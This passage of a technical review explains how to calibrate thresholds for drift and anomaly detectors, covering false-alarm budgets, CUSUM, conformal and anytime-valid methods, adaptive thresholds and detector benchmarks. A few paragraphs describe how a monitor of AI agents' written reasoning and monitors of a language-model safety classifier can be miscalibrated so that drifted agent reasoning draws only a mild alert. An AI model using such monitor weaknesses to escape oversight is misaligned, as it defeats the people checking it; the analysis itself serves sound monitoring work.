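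A guarantee also needs a lot of data. If the threshold is set at the highest of n calibration scores, its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only when all n scores fall below the correct threshold, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration* concludes that a factory inspection system with 150 normal images cannot guarantee a 1% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. Even the strictest available threshold would exceed that rate with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%. For 95% confidence, the factory would need 299 images and the bank would need about 13,100 hours of data, or 18 months.

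The bank could instead fit a curve to its 1,000 scores and extrapolate. A normal curve puts the threshold 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores actually follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which also has a single symmetric peak but has heavier tails, about 0.31% of drift-free scores would exceed that threshold. The bank would then get 27 false alarms a year instead of two. The false-alarm rate depends on the shape of the curve in a region where the bank has hardly any data.

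Setting a threshold by measured run length suffers from the same scarcity. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, a single-author preprint, Cao (2026) ran 500 drift-free streams for 205,000 steps under each of several settings. By the end, CUSUM had raised an alarm on at most three of the 500 streams in any setting. Cao notes that these counts cannot establish the average run length, and reports a failed attempt to match two monitors by their measured run lengths.

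Even when every run ends in an alarm, the waits vary so much that the average of 25 waits has a standard error of about 20%. An operator who tries several thresholds and keeps the lowest one that reaches the target is likely to pick one whose waits were long by chance, so its average wait will tend to be shorter on new runs.

### Fitting, calibrating and testing on the same data

Many detectors first learn from training data what normal data look like, and they fit the training data better than they fit new data. If the bank also calibrates the threshold on the training data, the scores, and therefore the threshold, will tend to be too low.

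Sánchez Andreu's 16.58% comes from a test of this kind. He used vibration data from three runs, each with 120 early records for reference. He cut each record into 31 overlapping windows, giving 3,720 per run, and used a neural network to convert each window into 1,280 numbers. The score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a window's numbers are from the reference average, allowing for how the numbers normally vary together. For each run, he calculated the average, the pattern of variation and the threshold from the same 3,720 windows.

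Sánchez Andreu used two networks, one trained on ordinary photographs and one that had apparently never been trained because of a loading error. In each case, four reference windows exceeded the threshold, which matches the nominal 0.1%. He then applied the threshold to 250 other normal records from each run, or 7,750 windows.

| Run | Untrained network | Network trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
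| 1st | 16.58% | 4.57% |
| 2nd | 0.50% | 2.05% |
| 4th | 0.05% | 3.52% |

Part of the excess probably comes from setting the threshold on the same data used to fit the detector. With a plain estimate of the variation and 3,720 independent, normally distributed windows, the average squared distance would be about 1,280 for the windows used in the fit and about 1,950 for new ones. Sánchez Andreu's estimate uses a correction that should shrink this gap but may not remove it.

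The first version of the preprint treated the two networks as if they had the same false-alarm rate. For the untrained network in the 4th run, it reported that worn-bearing windows exceeded the threshold 859.5 times as often as normal ones. That ratio compares 3,438 worn-bearing windows with four normal ones, so one more false alarm would have lowered it to 688.

In the new version, Sánchez Andreu also reset the thresholds so that every method flagged seven of the 7,750 held-out normal windows. This makes the comparison of detection rates fairer, but it turns the held-out windows into calibration data, so they can no longer test the false-alarm rate. He therefore presents the result as a diagnostic, not a working detector.

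Counting false alarms on the calibration data doesn't test a threshold, because the threshold was chosen to give the target rate on that data. A threshold set at the tenth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores flags about 1% of those scores, however badly it performs later. The OpenVLA warning counts described earlier have a milder form of this weakness, since the threshold came from the same clean episodes.

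### Overlapping windows

The beta distribution assumes independent scores, but Sánchez Andreu's windows are not independent. Neighbouring windows share half of their data, and all 31 windows in a record come from the same short stretch of the bearing's life. The four highest scores could therefore all come from one unusual record.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the windows in a record had the same score. The threshold would then effectively be the highest of 120 scores, and its true false-alarm rate would follow Beta(1, 120). That rate would average 0.8% instead of 0.1%, and it would exceed 2.5% for one threshold in 20.

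Dependence could therefore explain a rate such as 2.05%, but not one of 16.58%. Even in the extreme case, the chance of a true rate that high is 0.8342¹²⁰, less than one in a billion. Reuse of the reference data, a change in normal vibration between the reference and held-out records, or both must have contributed, but the study cannot separate these two causes.

The 0.05% in the 4th run is also weak evidence that the threshold was right, because it represents four windows, which might be neighbours in a single record.

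*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration* recommends calibrating on the independent unit. If images from one production batch resemble each other, the batch is the unit, and 150 images from ten batches count as about ten cases. If a bank's applicants vary from day to day, 1,000 hourly scores may contain little more information about that variation than 42 daily scores.

### Windows of different sizes

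A threshold is valid only for the window size used in calibration. Suppose the bank calibrates the PSI on weekly windows of 700 applicants, then applies the threshold to daily windows of 100. Chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.013 for a week but 0.09 for a day, by the 9/n approximation used earlier. A threshold of about 0.024 would therefore produce false alarms in 5% of normal weeks but on about 98% of normal days.

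The mismatch can be harder to spot when a detector compares two samples. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a monitor for AI agents, language-model systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Software converts each piece of an agent's written reasoning into a vector of numbers. The monitor compares the average direction of 500 approved vectors with that of the latest 100.

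A common way to calibrate such a monitor is to split the 500 approved vectors randomly in half, measure the distance between the halves' averages, and repeat. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, a threshold set this way to give 5% false alarms flagged normal agents about 90% of the time.

The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. The table compares the calibration with live use.

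| | Sample sizes | 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 250 and 250 | 0.008 |
| Live use | 500 and 100 | 0.012 |

The live variance is 1.5 times the calibration variance. For a single number, that would raise the false-alarm rate of a two-sided 5% test to only about 11%. The effect is larger for the simulated vectors because they have 128 dimensions, and the distance adds up random differences in nearly all of them. These differences largely average out, so normal distances all lie close to their mean.

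If the vectors vary equally in every direction, the 5% threshold is only about 1.2 times the mean calibration distance, while the mean live distance is 1.5 times it. About 94% of normal live windows would then exceed the threshold, close to the rate Narayanan and Nagaraj found. The vectors were synthetic, but the calculation suggests the same mistake would matter with real vectors too, though less if most of their variation lies in a few directions.

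Calibration can also set the threshold too high. For low-risk agents, the monitor has only 50 approved vectors, so calibration compares 25 vectors with 25, while live use compares 50 with 100. The threshold came out at 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052. As a result, the monitor raised only the milder of its two alerts for one agent whose reasoning had drifted. An evaluator who counted only false alarms would have missed this problem, because a threshold that is too high produces few of them.

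### When normal conditions change

Calibration data show what was normal during calibration. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested monitors for a safety classifier, which decides whether a language model's answers are safe to pass on. One monitor, adapted from a method called ATC, raises an alarm when the classifier's confidence falls below a cut-off too often.

Sandoval and Topcu set the alarm threshold using drift-free data, accepting a 30% chance of a false alarm in a stream of 19,000 cases. ATC then raised an alarm in all 90 drift-free test streams. The share of low-confidence cases was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the live data.

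The longer a monitor accumulates evidence, the smaller the baseline error that will trigger a false alarm. At 6.1%, a stream of 19,000 cases would contain about 1,160 low-confidence ones, with a standard deviation of 33. At 7.3%, only 1.2 percentage points higher, it contains about 1,390, or seven standard deviations more.

Chance variation in the calibration sample may account for much of the gap between 6.1% and 7.3%, so it isn't clear that conditions changed. The paper's own monitor took its baseline from the first 2,000 cases. If ATC did the same, the gap is only about two standard errors.

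Results at a stricter allowance of 5% fit this explanation. ATC raised false alarms in 87 of the 90 streams when Sandoval and Topcu treated the 6.1% as exact, but in eight when they accounted for its uncertainty. At the 30% allowance, however, ATC failed in all 90 streams either way.

Two other monitors had the same 30% allowance. One raised false alarms in 14 of the 90 streams, and the other in none. False-alarm rates for the same nominal target therefore ranged from 0% to 100% across the three monitors. These results show that a calibrated monitor can miss its target badly. However, all 90 streams were generated from one source stream with different random seeds, so they are closer to one test case than to 90 and can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

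In Cao's study, conditions did change, but the change was harmless. A model trained on Californian census records predicted people's incomes. A monitor checked the inputs and requested true labels whenever the previous block of records looked unusual. Cao set this trigger on Californian data so that it would request between 0.2% and 1% of labels.

When the records switched from California to the District of Columbia, the trigger requested about 99.8% of labels, although the model's error rate had fallen from 17.1% to 14.9%. That is roughly 199,600 requests per 200,000 records, instead of 400 to 2,000. The threshold was still right for Californian records, but every block from the new population looked unusual compared with them.

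Cao's monitor raises alarms based only on labels, so the main result here was extra labelling. A detector that used the same trigger as its alarm would have been in alarm almost all the time. Whether those alarms would be false depends on whether every change counts as drift or only harmful changes do.

A bank that calibrates only in spring has the same problem every December, and no correction for sample size can solve it.

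### Tuning on the events to be predicted

An operator with records of past events may choose the threshold that would have predicted them best, which can break the false-alarm budget. Suppose the bank has five past falls in accuracy and lowers the threshold until each fall has an alarm in the week before it. The threshold then has to be as low as the smallest of the highest scores from those five weeks. If the score is hourly and useless for predicting falls, a threshold set at the highest of the 168 scores before a single fall gives an average false-alarm rate of 1/169, or about 0.6%. Covering all five falls raises the average to about 1.4%, or 119 false alarms a year.

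A bank that also checks the false-alarm count can still choose a setting that exceeds its limit. Suppose the limit is two false alarms a year, and the bank tries 20 unrelated settings that each have a true rate of four. In a single year of records, each setting has a 24% chance of showing two or fewer, so about five of the 20 will appear to meet the limit although none does.

A setting can predict every past event by chance. If each of 20 settings independently has a 50% chance of predicting each event, the probability that at least one predicts all five past events is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. A threshold chosen because it had the best record on past data may therefore miss events and raise too many false alarms on new data.

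Sandoval and Topcu guarded against part of this problem by choosing three of their monitor's settings on one type of simulated attack and reporting detection on ten other types. For one of these settings, a confidence boundary, one alternative exceeded the false-alarm allowance and another delayed detection by 28%.

The false-alarm test reused the drift-free stream from the tuning stage. Of the 30 versions of the stream used in tuning, four had a false alarm (13%), compared with ten of the other 60 (17%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so tuning on this stream seems to have done little to lower the measured false-alarm rate. But all 90 versions come from the same source, so the 60 not used in tuning are only weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on new traffic.

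## Which ways of setting a threshold keep to the budget, and what do they cost?

A bank can correct a threshold for chance error in the calibration sample, or for a calibration procedure that differs from live use. Changes in what counts as normal are harder to handle, because a threshold that adapts to them also adapts to faults.

### Replaying whole blocks of time

The most direct remedy is to run the complete alarm rule on normal data. Suppose the bank has two years of normal hourly scores and accepts two false alarms a year. It cuts the first year into 52 weekly blocks and builds artificial years by drawing 52 blocks at random with replacement. It runs the complete rule on each artificial year, including any sliding windows, merging of alarms and restarts, and picks the lowest threshold that gives at most two false alarms a year on average. It then runs the rule once on the unused second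 year.

Weekly blocks keep the correlation between neighbouring hours, while formulas that assume independent scores leave it out. The blocks should be much longer than the detector's window, because every join between blocks is an artificial break. Replaying the live rule also exposes errors such as the mismatched sample sizes in Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor.

The result is only an estimate, because a replay contains no weeks worse than those in the calibration year. A threshold just above that year's highest score would give no false alarms in any artificial year, whatever its true false-alarm rate. The second year can reveal only a large error.

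Replaying the full rule matters most when a monitor combines several alarms. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) monitors robots with two risk scores, one for the current camera image and one for the predicted result of the robot's next actions. It sets a separate threshold for each score on held-out successful runs and raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. If each score alone flags 5% of successful runs, the combination could flag up to 10%. Replaying successful runs through the combined rule would give the actual figure.

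Xu's (2026) mortgage preprint, *Which Loans, Not How Many*, comes close to block replay. Its monitor checks the calibration slope of models that predict which borrowers will pay off their loans early. A slope of 1 means the log-odds of early repayment differ between loans as much as the model predicts, and a lower slope means they differ less. Xu tolerated slopes down to 0.646.

To set a threshold, Xu simulated 1,024 histories in which the slope was always exactly 0.646. He kept each month's real loans and the real number of early repayments, but drew at random which loans were repaid early. He recorded the monitor's highest score in each history and set the threshold at the 974th-lowest of these scores, which about 5% of histories exceed. On 1,024 new simulated histories, the false-alarm probability was between 3.8% and 5.4% for each of eight model records.

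That is close to the target, but both sets of histories used the same real months. A bank that began monitoring in 2004 could not have known which loans it would hold in 2015. The test shows that the procedure works when future data resemble the replayed data, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Limits with a safety margin

The bank can also raise the threshold in case the calibration sample made it too low. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, choose the size of the increase so that a set share of calibration samples, say 90%, give an acceptable ARL0.

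Gandy and Kvaløy use the example of a CUSUM designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation in normally distributed scores. If the bank knows the pre-drift mean exactly, a threshold of 2.84 gives an ARL0 of 100. In practice it must estimate the mean, and an estimate that is too low makes every new score look high. They found that this estimation error substantially affects ARL0 even with 1,000 calibration scores.

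Their bootstrap works as follows.

1. Fit a distribution to the calibration scores, and find the threshold that would give the target ARL0 if the fit were exact.
2. Draw an artificial calibration sample from the fitted distribution. Estimate the mean from it, and find the threshold that seems right.
3. Find the threshold that this estimated mean really requires, which is possible because the artificial data come from a known distribution. Record how far the threshold in step 2 falls short.
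4. Repeat many times, and raise the threshold from step 1 by a margin that covers the shortfall in 90% of repetitions.

The table shows the margin for their example, calculated with the approximation for CUSUM given earlier. The last column is the average delay in detecting the one-standard-deviation rise when the estimated mean is right.

| Calibration scores | ARL0 at a threshold of 2.84, unluckiest 10% of samples | Threshold for the 90% guarantee | Delay in observations |
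|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 46 | 3.85 | 8.0 |
| 100 | below 57 | 3.50 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | below 83 | 3.03 | 6.4 |
| Mean known exactly | 100 | 2.84 | 6.0 |

With 100 calibration scores, the guarantee adds just over one observation to the delay. Gandy and Kvaløy also call the added delay modest, but it is larger for small changes. For a rise of half a standard deviation, the same margin lengthens the delay from about 16 observations to 22. In return, a bank with a perfect estimate gets an ARL0 of about 200, twice its target.

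The guarantee is approximate, and the method as described treats the scores as independent. The bank can resample the calibration scores to avoid assuming a particular distribution, but these scores may include too few extreme values. For tests that use one score at a time, Gandy and Kvaløy therefore prefer to fit a distribution to the scores, and the result then depends on the shape of its tail.

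Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior*, objects that limits of this kind are often quite wide, lengthen detection delays and are hard to explain to users. He instead caps the probability of a false alarm within a planned number of checks, for example at 25% in 1,000 checks. This is easier to explain, but the probability is an average over calibration samples, so a bank with an unlucky sample could still have a much higher probability of a false alarm.

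Knoth also shows why it is a mistake to adjust a threshold to fix the average ARL0 across calibration samples. He cites published results for a chart that monitors variance, with thresholds adjusted to an average ARL0 of about 370. With ten calibration batches, the chart took an average of 13.1 checks to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation, compared with 22.6 when the normal variance was known exactly. The chart appeared to work better with less data because a few extremely long waits for a false alarm inflated the average ARL0. The adjustment lowered the threshold to compensate, which made early false alarms more likely.

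### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value ranks each new score among the calibration scores. Ahmed uses this formula for RankShift, his monitor of system logs:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration scores, and the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most α. The method assumes that calibration scores and future normal scores are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties only make alarms rarer. This bound holds for any distribution of scores, even when n is small.

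With 1,000 calibration scores and α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. This is almost the same rule as the bank's threshold at the tenth-highest score, so the true false-alarm rate varies just as much from one calibration set to another. The conformal guarantee covers only the average across calibration sets.

The bank can get a guarantee for the calibration set it has by setting the threshold at a higher-ranked score. If it uses the k-th highest score, the true rate exceeds α only when fewer than k calibration scores lie above the correct threshold. If the scores are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. With 1,000 scores, the bank has to use the fifth-highest to be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 1%. The average rate is then 0.5%, which leaves half the allowance unused. With 10,000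 scores, it can use the 84th-highest, which gives an average rate of 0.84%.

Neither version helps if the bank has too few scores for the false-alarm budget. With 1,000 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A budget of two false alarms a year requires a p-value of 0.023% or less, so the detector would meet its guarantee but could never raise an alarm.

In Ahmed's tests on three sets of logs, the false-alarm rate was 3.8% to 4.6% against a target of 5%. But he divided normal windows at random into reference, calibration and test sets, which makes them nearly exchangeable. A live monitor calibrates on earlier data and tests on later data, so a trend or seasonal pattern can break the assumption of exchangeability.

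A detector can also miss many more anomalous windows at a stricter level. When Ahmed lowered the target from 5% to 1%, the share of anomalous windows that RankShift detected fell from 76% to 49% on the BGL log and from 21% to 2.4% on Thunderbird.

### Anytime-valid monitoring

A conformal p-value limits the probability of a false alarm in one test. A bank that wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm has so far had to decide in advance how long to monitor. Anytime-valid methods remove that requirement, because their guarantee holds no matter how often or how long the bank checks the data.

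They can be understood as betting. Suppose a gambler bets, before each new score arrives, that the distribution has changed. An e-value is the payoff for each unit staked. It is never negative, and if nothing has changed, its average given the past is at most 1. A gambler who starts with one unit and always stakes everything has a fortune equal to the product of the e-values so far. This running product is a simple example of an e-process. Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large by chance:

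P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the limit is 20, because fair bets cannot make money on average. If the fortune had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, a gambler who stopped there would average more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit, the starting stake. A monitor that raises an alarm when the e-process reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

In the preprint *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) applies this to models that predict a whole probability distribution. His PITMonitor computes the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. If a model gives a house a 90% chance of selling for at most $300,000 and it sells for exactly that, the PIT is 0.9. A change in the distribution of PITs means the relationship between predictions and outcomes has changed.

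PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among all earlier ones and converts the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, all p-values are equally likely. The monitor sorts the p-values into 100 bins and bets more on bins that have been popular so far. If a bin holds 3% of earlier p-values instead of the expected 1%, the payoff for landing in it is 3. (Each bin starts with a count of one, so no payoff is ever zero.)

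A change could come at any time, so the monitor divides its initial unit among all possible starting points. Bets that start at record t get a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)), and these stakes add up to exactly 1. This preserves the 5% guarantee but makes late changes harder to detect. A bet that starts at record 2,501 has a stake of about one 6.3-millionth, so it would have to grow about 125-million-fold to reach 20 on its own.

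Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 synthetic streams, each with 2,500 normal records followed by 2,500 changed ones, and compared it with ADWIN at its default settings.

| | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with a false alarm in the first 2,500 records | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Mean delay, abrupt change | 77 records | 27 records |
| Mean delay, gradual change | 189 records | 27 records |
| Mean delay, change that spreads in three steps | 1,919 records | 115 records |

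Both detectors found the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was faster and had fewer false alarms, so PITMonitor's guarantee had no visible benefit over 2,500 records. The guarantee could matter over a longer period, because it keeps the total probability of a false alarm at or below 5% however long PITMonitor runs. If ADWIN's false alarms continued at the same rate, its total probability would pass 5% after about 14,000 records.

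That comparison favours PITMonitor only on false alarms, because long stable periods also make it less sensitive. Its betting pattern becomes slow to adjust, and new PITs gradually join the data that later ones are compared with. It may miss a change after such a period, as Farran acknowledges. The guarantee also assumes that the PITs are independent and have a constant distribution, so correlation or harmless seasonal changes could cause extra false alarms. PITMonitor also needs the true outcomes.

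### Monitoring harm with few labels

Anytime-valid methods can also limit false alarms about harm. Zhang and colleagues define a harmful shift by comparing the running risk with R₀ + ε. They combine a few true labels with many unlabeled cases, and use a second model, which may be inaccurate, to supply synthetic labels.

Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 12% of the 10,000 unlabelled cases according to the synthetic labels. On the operator's 100 cases with true labels, the model's error rate is 15% by the true labels and 11% by the synthetic ones. The synthetic labels therefore seem to understate the error rate by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 4% = 16%. A setting controls how much weight the synthetic labels get.

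The monitor combines these estimates into a lower bound on the running risk that holds at all times with a chosen probability. It also computes an upper bound on R₀ from normal data, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

This guarantee holds whatever the quality of the synthetic labels, but it requires some true labels at every step, drawn from the same distribution as the unlabelled cases. The cases must also be independent, and the loss must be between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues report earlier and more accurate detection than existing methods achieve on image classification, language model and telecommunications tasks.

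The bounds make small amounts of harm hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as one way to compute the upper bound on R₀ when all the labels are real. It adds √(ln(1/0.025)/(2n)) to the measured risk, or 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 labelled cases. If the measured risk is 10% and ε is 5 points, the lower bound on the running risk has to exceed 19.3% before the monitor raises an alarm. With 10,000 labels, that threshold falls to 16.4%. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter bound for their own method, but it still needs a margin for uncertainty.

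### Ever, or only on average?

Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter than requiring a minimum ARL0. Xu's study includes one monitor of each kind, both with a threshold of 20.

The stricter monitor multiplies monthly e-values from a fixed start. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The other monitor adds a new unit to its stake every month, so its total after t months averages at most t if the slope stays within tolerance. The total therefore takes at least 20 months on average to reach 20. This guarantees an ARL0 of at least 20 months, but a false alarm can become certain in the long run.

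In simulated histories of 144 months with the slope at the tolerance limit, the second monitor crossed the threshold of 20 in 49% to 58% of cases, about ten times the limit of 5%. If the waits are roughly exponential, the actual ARL0 was between 170 and 210 months, far longer than the guaranteed ARL0. An operator who chose the threshold from the guarantee alone would therefore accept slower detection than her budget required.

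A fixed start can delay an alarm, because the product of e-values tends to shrink during a long normal period and later evidence must first make up the loss. On one of Xu's six real records from 2004 to 2015, the monitor that renews its stake raised an alarm in December 2005, 17 months before the fixed-start monitor. On two other records, only the monitor that renews its stake raised an alarm. The true slope on these records is unknown, so the extra alarms could have been false.

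### A delay of 45 months against 16

Xu also compared the monitor that renews its stake with a CUSUM in a simulation with 4,000 loans a month. From month 49, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. Both methods detected nearly every change, with a median delay of 45 months for Xu's monitor and 16 months for CUSUM.

Xu set both thresholds by simulation, aiming for a 5% chance of a false alarm within 144 months, so this drawback does not come from using an anytime-valid threshold. For his own monitor, the simulation gave a threshold of about 750 instead of 20.

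The two monitors also had similar false-alarm rates in only one situation, as the table shows.

| Simulated situation | Xu's monitor raises an alarm | CUSUM raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slope constant at the limit, 0.646 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Slope constant at 0.70, within tolerance | 0% | 10.75% |
| Slope falls from 1 to 0.85, within tolerance | 0% | 98.5% |
| More early repayments, same slope | 0% | 81% |
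| Different mix of loans, same slope | 0% | 74% |

Xu used the first row for calibration, and the difference there could be due to chance, since each figure comes from 400 runs. In the other rows, CUSUM raises many alarms that Xu's monitor avoids by design. For each month, Xu's monitor uses only which loans people paid off early, given how many they paid off, so a wave of refinancing that raises every borrower's odds by the same factor doesn't affect it.

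CUSUM's speed comes partly from responding to changes that the bank had decided to tolerate. If the slope fell steadily, it left the tolerated range about nine months after the onset. CUSUM's median alarm came about seven months after the slope left that range, and Xu's came about three years after it did. A bank that wants to know about any change would prefer CUSUM, but one that wants alarms only when the slope falls too far would have to weigh Xu's longer delay against the false alarms in the table. Three years may be too long for either bank.

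### Thresholds that follow the scores

An adaptive threshold rises after each alarm and falls slightly when there is none. In *adaptive conformal inference*, a well-known method of this kind, the adjustment applies to a confidence level. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, a single-author preprint, analyses a version that adjusts the threshold directly:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(e(t) − α)

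Here q(t) is the threshold at time t, and e(t) is 1 if the score exceeds it and 0 otherwise (this is not an e-value). The target alarm rate is α, and η controls how fast the threshold moves. With α = 1% and η = 0.01, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099, and an hour without one lowers it by 0.0001.

Adding up the updates from time 1 to T cancels all the thresholds in between:

number of alarms − αT = (q(T + 1) − q(1)) / η

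If the threshold stays within a range of width D, the alarm rate differs from α by at most D/(ηT), which shrinks to zero over time. This holds for any data, with no assumption of independence or exchangeability. But the bound comes from the update rule, so an alarm rate of 1% is no evidence that the data are normal.

Suppose every score suddenly rises by δ = 1 and stays there. The threshold eventually rises by 1 too, which takes δ/η = 100 extra alarms. The alarm rate then returns to 1%, although the fault is still present.

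Now suppose the scores rise by c = 0.0001 an hour. To keep up, the threshold has to rise at the same rate on average, which requires an extra c/η = 0.01 alarms an hour. The alarm rate goes from 1% to 2% and stays there for as long as the scores keep rising.

The table compares the two, assuming that the normal scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Sudden rise of 1 | Rise of 0.0001 an hour for 10,000 hours |
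|---|---|---|
| Total rise | 1 | 1 |
| Extra alarms | 100 | about 100 |
| Alarm rate | jumps to 9%, then falls back to 1% | about 2% |
| Timing of the extra alarms | about half in the first seven weeks | evenly over nearly 14 months |

Atarmla checked both results in simulations with α = 10% and η = 0.05. Sudden rises of between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations produced exactly δ/η extra alarms in all 50 runs of each size. If δ is not a multiple of η, the number can be off by up to one. A slow rise of eight standard deviations did not push the alarm rate above 14% in any window, while a sudden rise of four standard deviations pushed it to 26%.

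The threshold can keep up only if c is less than η(1 − α), the most the threshold can rise in one step. With the bank's settings, that limit is 0.0099 an hour. If the scores rise faster than this for long enough, the detector raises an alarm nearly every hour.

A larger η makes the extra alarms after a harmless change end sooner, but it also hides faults that develop faster. An adaptive threshold would have helped with the switch from Californian to District of Columbia records in Cao's study, where the model's error rate fell. It would have been harmful if the error rate had risen.

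### Finding the drift that an adaptive threshold hides

The simplest check is to plot the threshold. In the slow example, it climbs by about 1 over 14 months, which is easy to see even though the alarm rate is only 2%.

An operator can also test whether alarms are too frequent. The number of alarms from an adaptive threshold varies less over long periods than it would if alarms were independent, because each alarm makes the next less likely. In Atarmla's simulations, the alarm rate over 800 steps had a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for independent alarms. When drift raised the alarm rate from 10% to 11.6%, a test using the 0.4-point figure detected every case, while a test that assumed independence detected 12%. Neither test raised a false alarm in 40 runs.

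These checks show that the scores are drifting, but not whether the drift is harmless. Suppose the bank must tolerate normal drift of up to v an hour in either direction, and allows at most a 5% chance of a false alarm for every such drift. A fault that raises the scores by v an hour produces the same data as a harmless upward drift at that rate, so a detector that meets the bank's requirement can raise an alarm over the fault at most 5% of the time.

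A fault can remain hidden even if it moves the scores twice as fast as normal drift. If normal drift lowers the scores by v an hour while a fault raises them by 2v, the scores rise by v an hour overall, which looks like harmless drift. With v = 0.0001 standard deviations, the fault could add 1.75 standard deviations in a year while the scores rose by only half that. Atarmla's proof covers every detector that uses only the scores, including anytime-valid ones.

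This is a worst case, since the normal drift has to move in the opposite direction to the fault, at its maximum rate. If the bank knows that such drift is rare, a detector can do better on average. The bank can also narrow the range of drift the detector tolerates, for example by modelling the December rise in spending instead of allowing the same rise in any month. Otherwise, it needs information beyond the scores. Labels for a small random sample of recent cases would show whether the model was getting worse, but for the scorecard, those labels arrive a year late.

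## Which detectors do best, and how far do the rankings hold?

A benchmark runs each detector at particular settings, so its ranking reflects those settings as well as the methods. Two benchmarks from 2026 share nine detectors. One used tuned settings and the other used the defaults, and a detector near the bottom of the first ranking did fairly well in the second.

### A benchmark of tuned detectors

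Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, into which they injected four types of drift in abrupt and gradual form. The model was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as records arrive.

They conclude that three detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, do best overall. All three compare the model's recent errors with older ones. SEED is related to ADWIN and works on blocks of records. STEPD compares accuracy in a short recent window with accuracy before it. ABCD tries many splits of a variable-length window. The table gives average F1 scores on abrupt drifts for these three and some of the other detectors. HDDM-A monitors the average error, and ABCD(X) is a version of ABCD that monitors the features.

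| | Feature filtering | Feature permutation | Class prior | Label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ABCD | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| HDDM-A | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

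SEED and STEPD are close to the top of the error-based detectors in every column. ABCD's position is less secure because its average over the four types is 0.26, compared with about 0.24 for ADWIN and HDDM-A, and its average rank on gradual drifts is only eighth of 14. Its main advantage is that it raises few false alarms for a detector of its accuracy.

ABCD(X) detected nearly every feature permutation and almost nothing else. It missed the label swaps because it doesn't use labels. But it also missed feature filtering, which changes the inputs substantially by removing every record with a value above the median. ABCD(X) learns to compress records and monitors how well it can reconstruct them, so it may have missed the filtering because the remaining records were as easy to reconstruct as before.

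Even the best scores are low. When labels swapped gradually, SEED's precision was 23%, so about three in four of its alarms were false. For comparison, a detector that raises an alarm at every record has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of the stream inside the detection window. For an abrupt drift in the Electricity dataset, that share is 2,500/45,312, or 5.5%, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.055/1.055 ≈ 0.10. This detector's average F1 over all seven datasets is also about 0.10. On abrupt label swaps, DDM and Page-Hinkley had slightly lower F1 scores than that.

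For gradual drifts, the window is twice as long, and the constant alarm has an average precision of about 11%. Only SEED, STEPD and ABCD had higher precision on gradual label swaps, which is better evidence for the three leaders than their ranks are.

### What tuning changed

Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets, keeping whichever of 30 random settings had the highest average F1, and tested it on the seventh. Tuning raised the median F1 of most detectors, but not SEED's. They attribute much of STEPD's success to tuning. They found that Page-Hinkley and EWMA, which monitors a weighted average of errors, did badly at any setting.

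The search was more thorough for some detectors than for others. ADWIN had only six possible settings, while SEED had 700 (5 × 4 × 5 × 7), so 30 tries covered about 4% of SEED's. SEED's defaults may be very good, or the search may have missed better settings.

Tuning for F1 also seems to have made some detectors raise alarms almost constantly. On label swaps, DDM's recall was 21% for abrupt drifts but 78% for gradual ones, which should be harder to detect. The recall of RDDM, a variant of DDM that discards old data, rose from 29% to 100%. Their precision on the gradual swaps was 6% and 8%, lower than if they had raised an alarm at every record. The longer window for gradual drifts accounts for part of the rise in recall. But a constant alarm has an average F1 of about 0.19 on gradual drifts, nearly twice its score on abrupt ones, so the search was more likely to choose very sensitive settings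 for gradual drifts.

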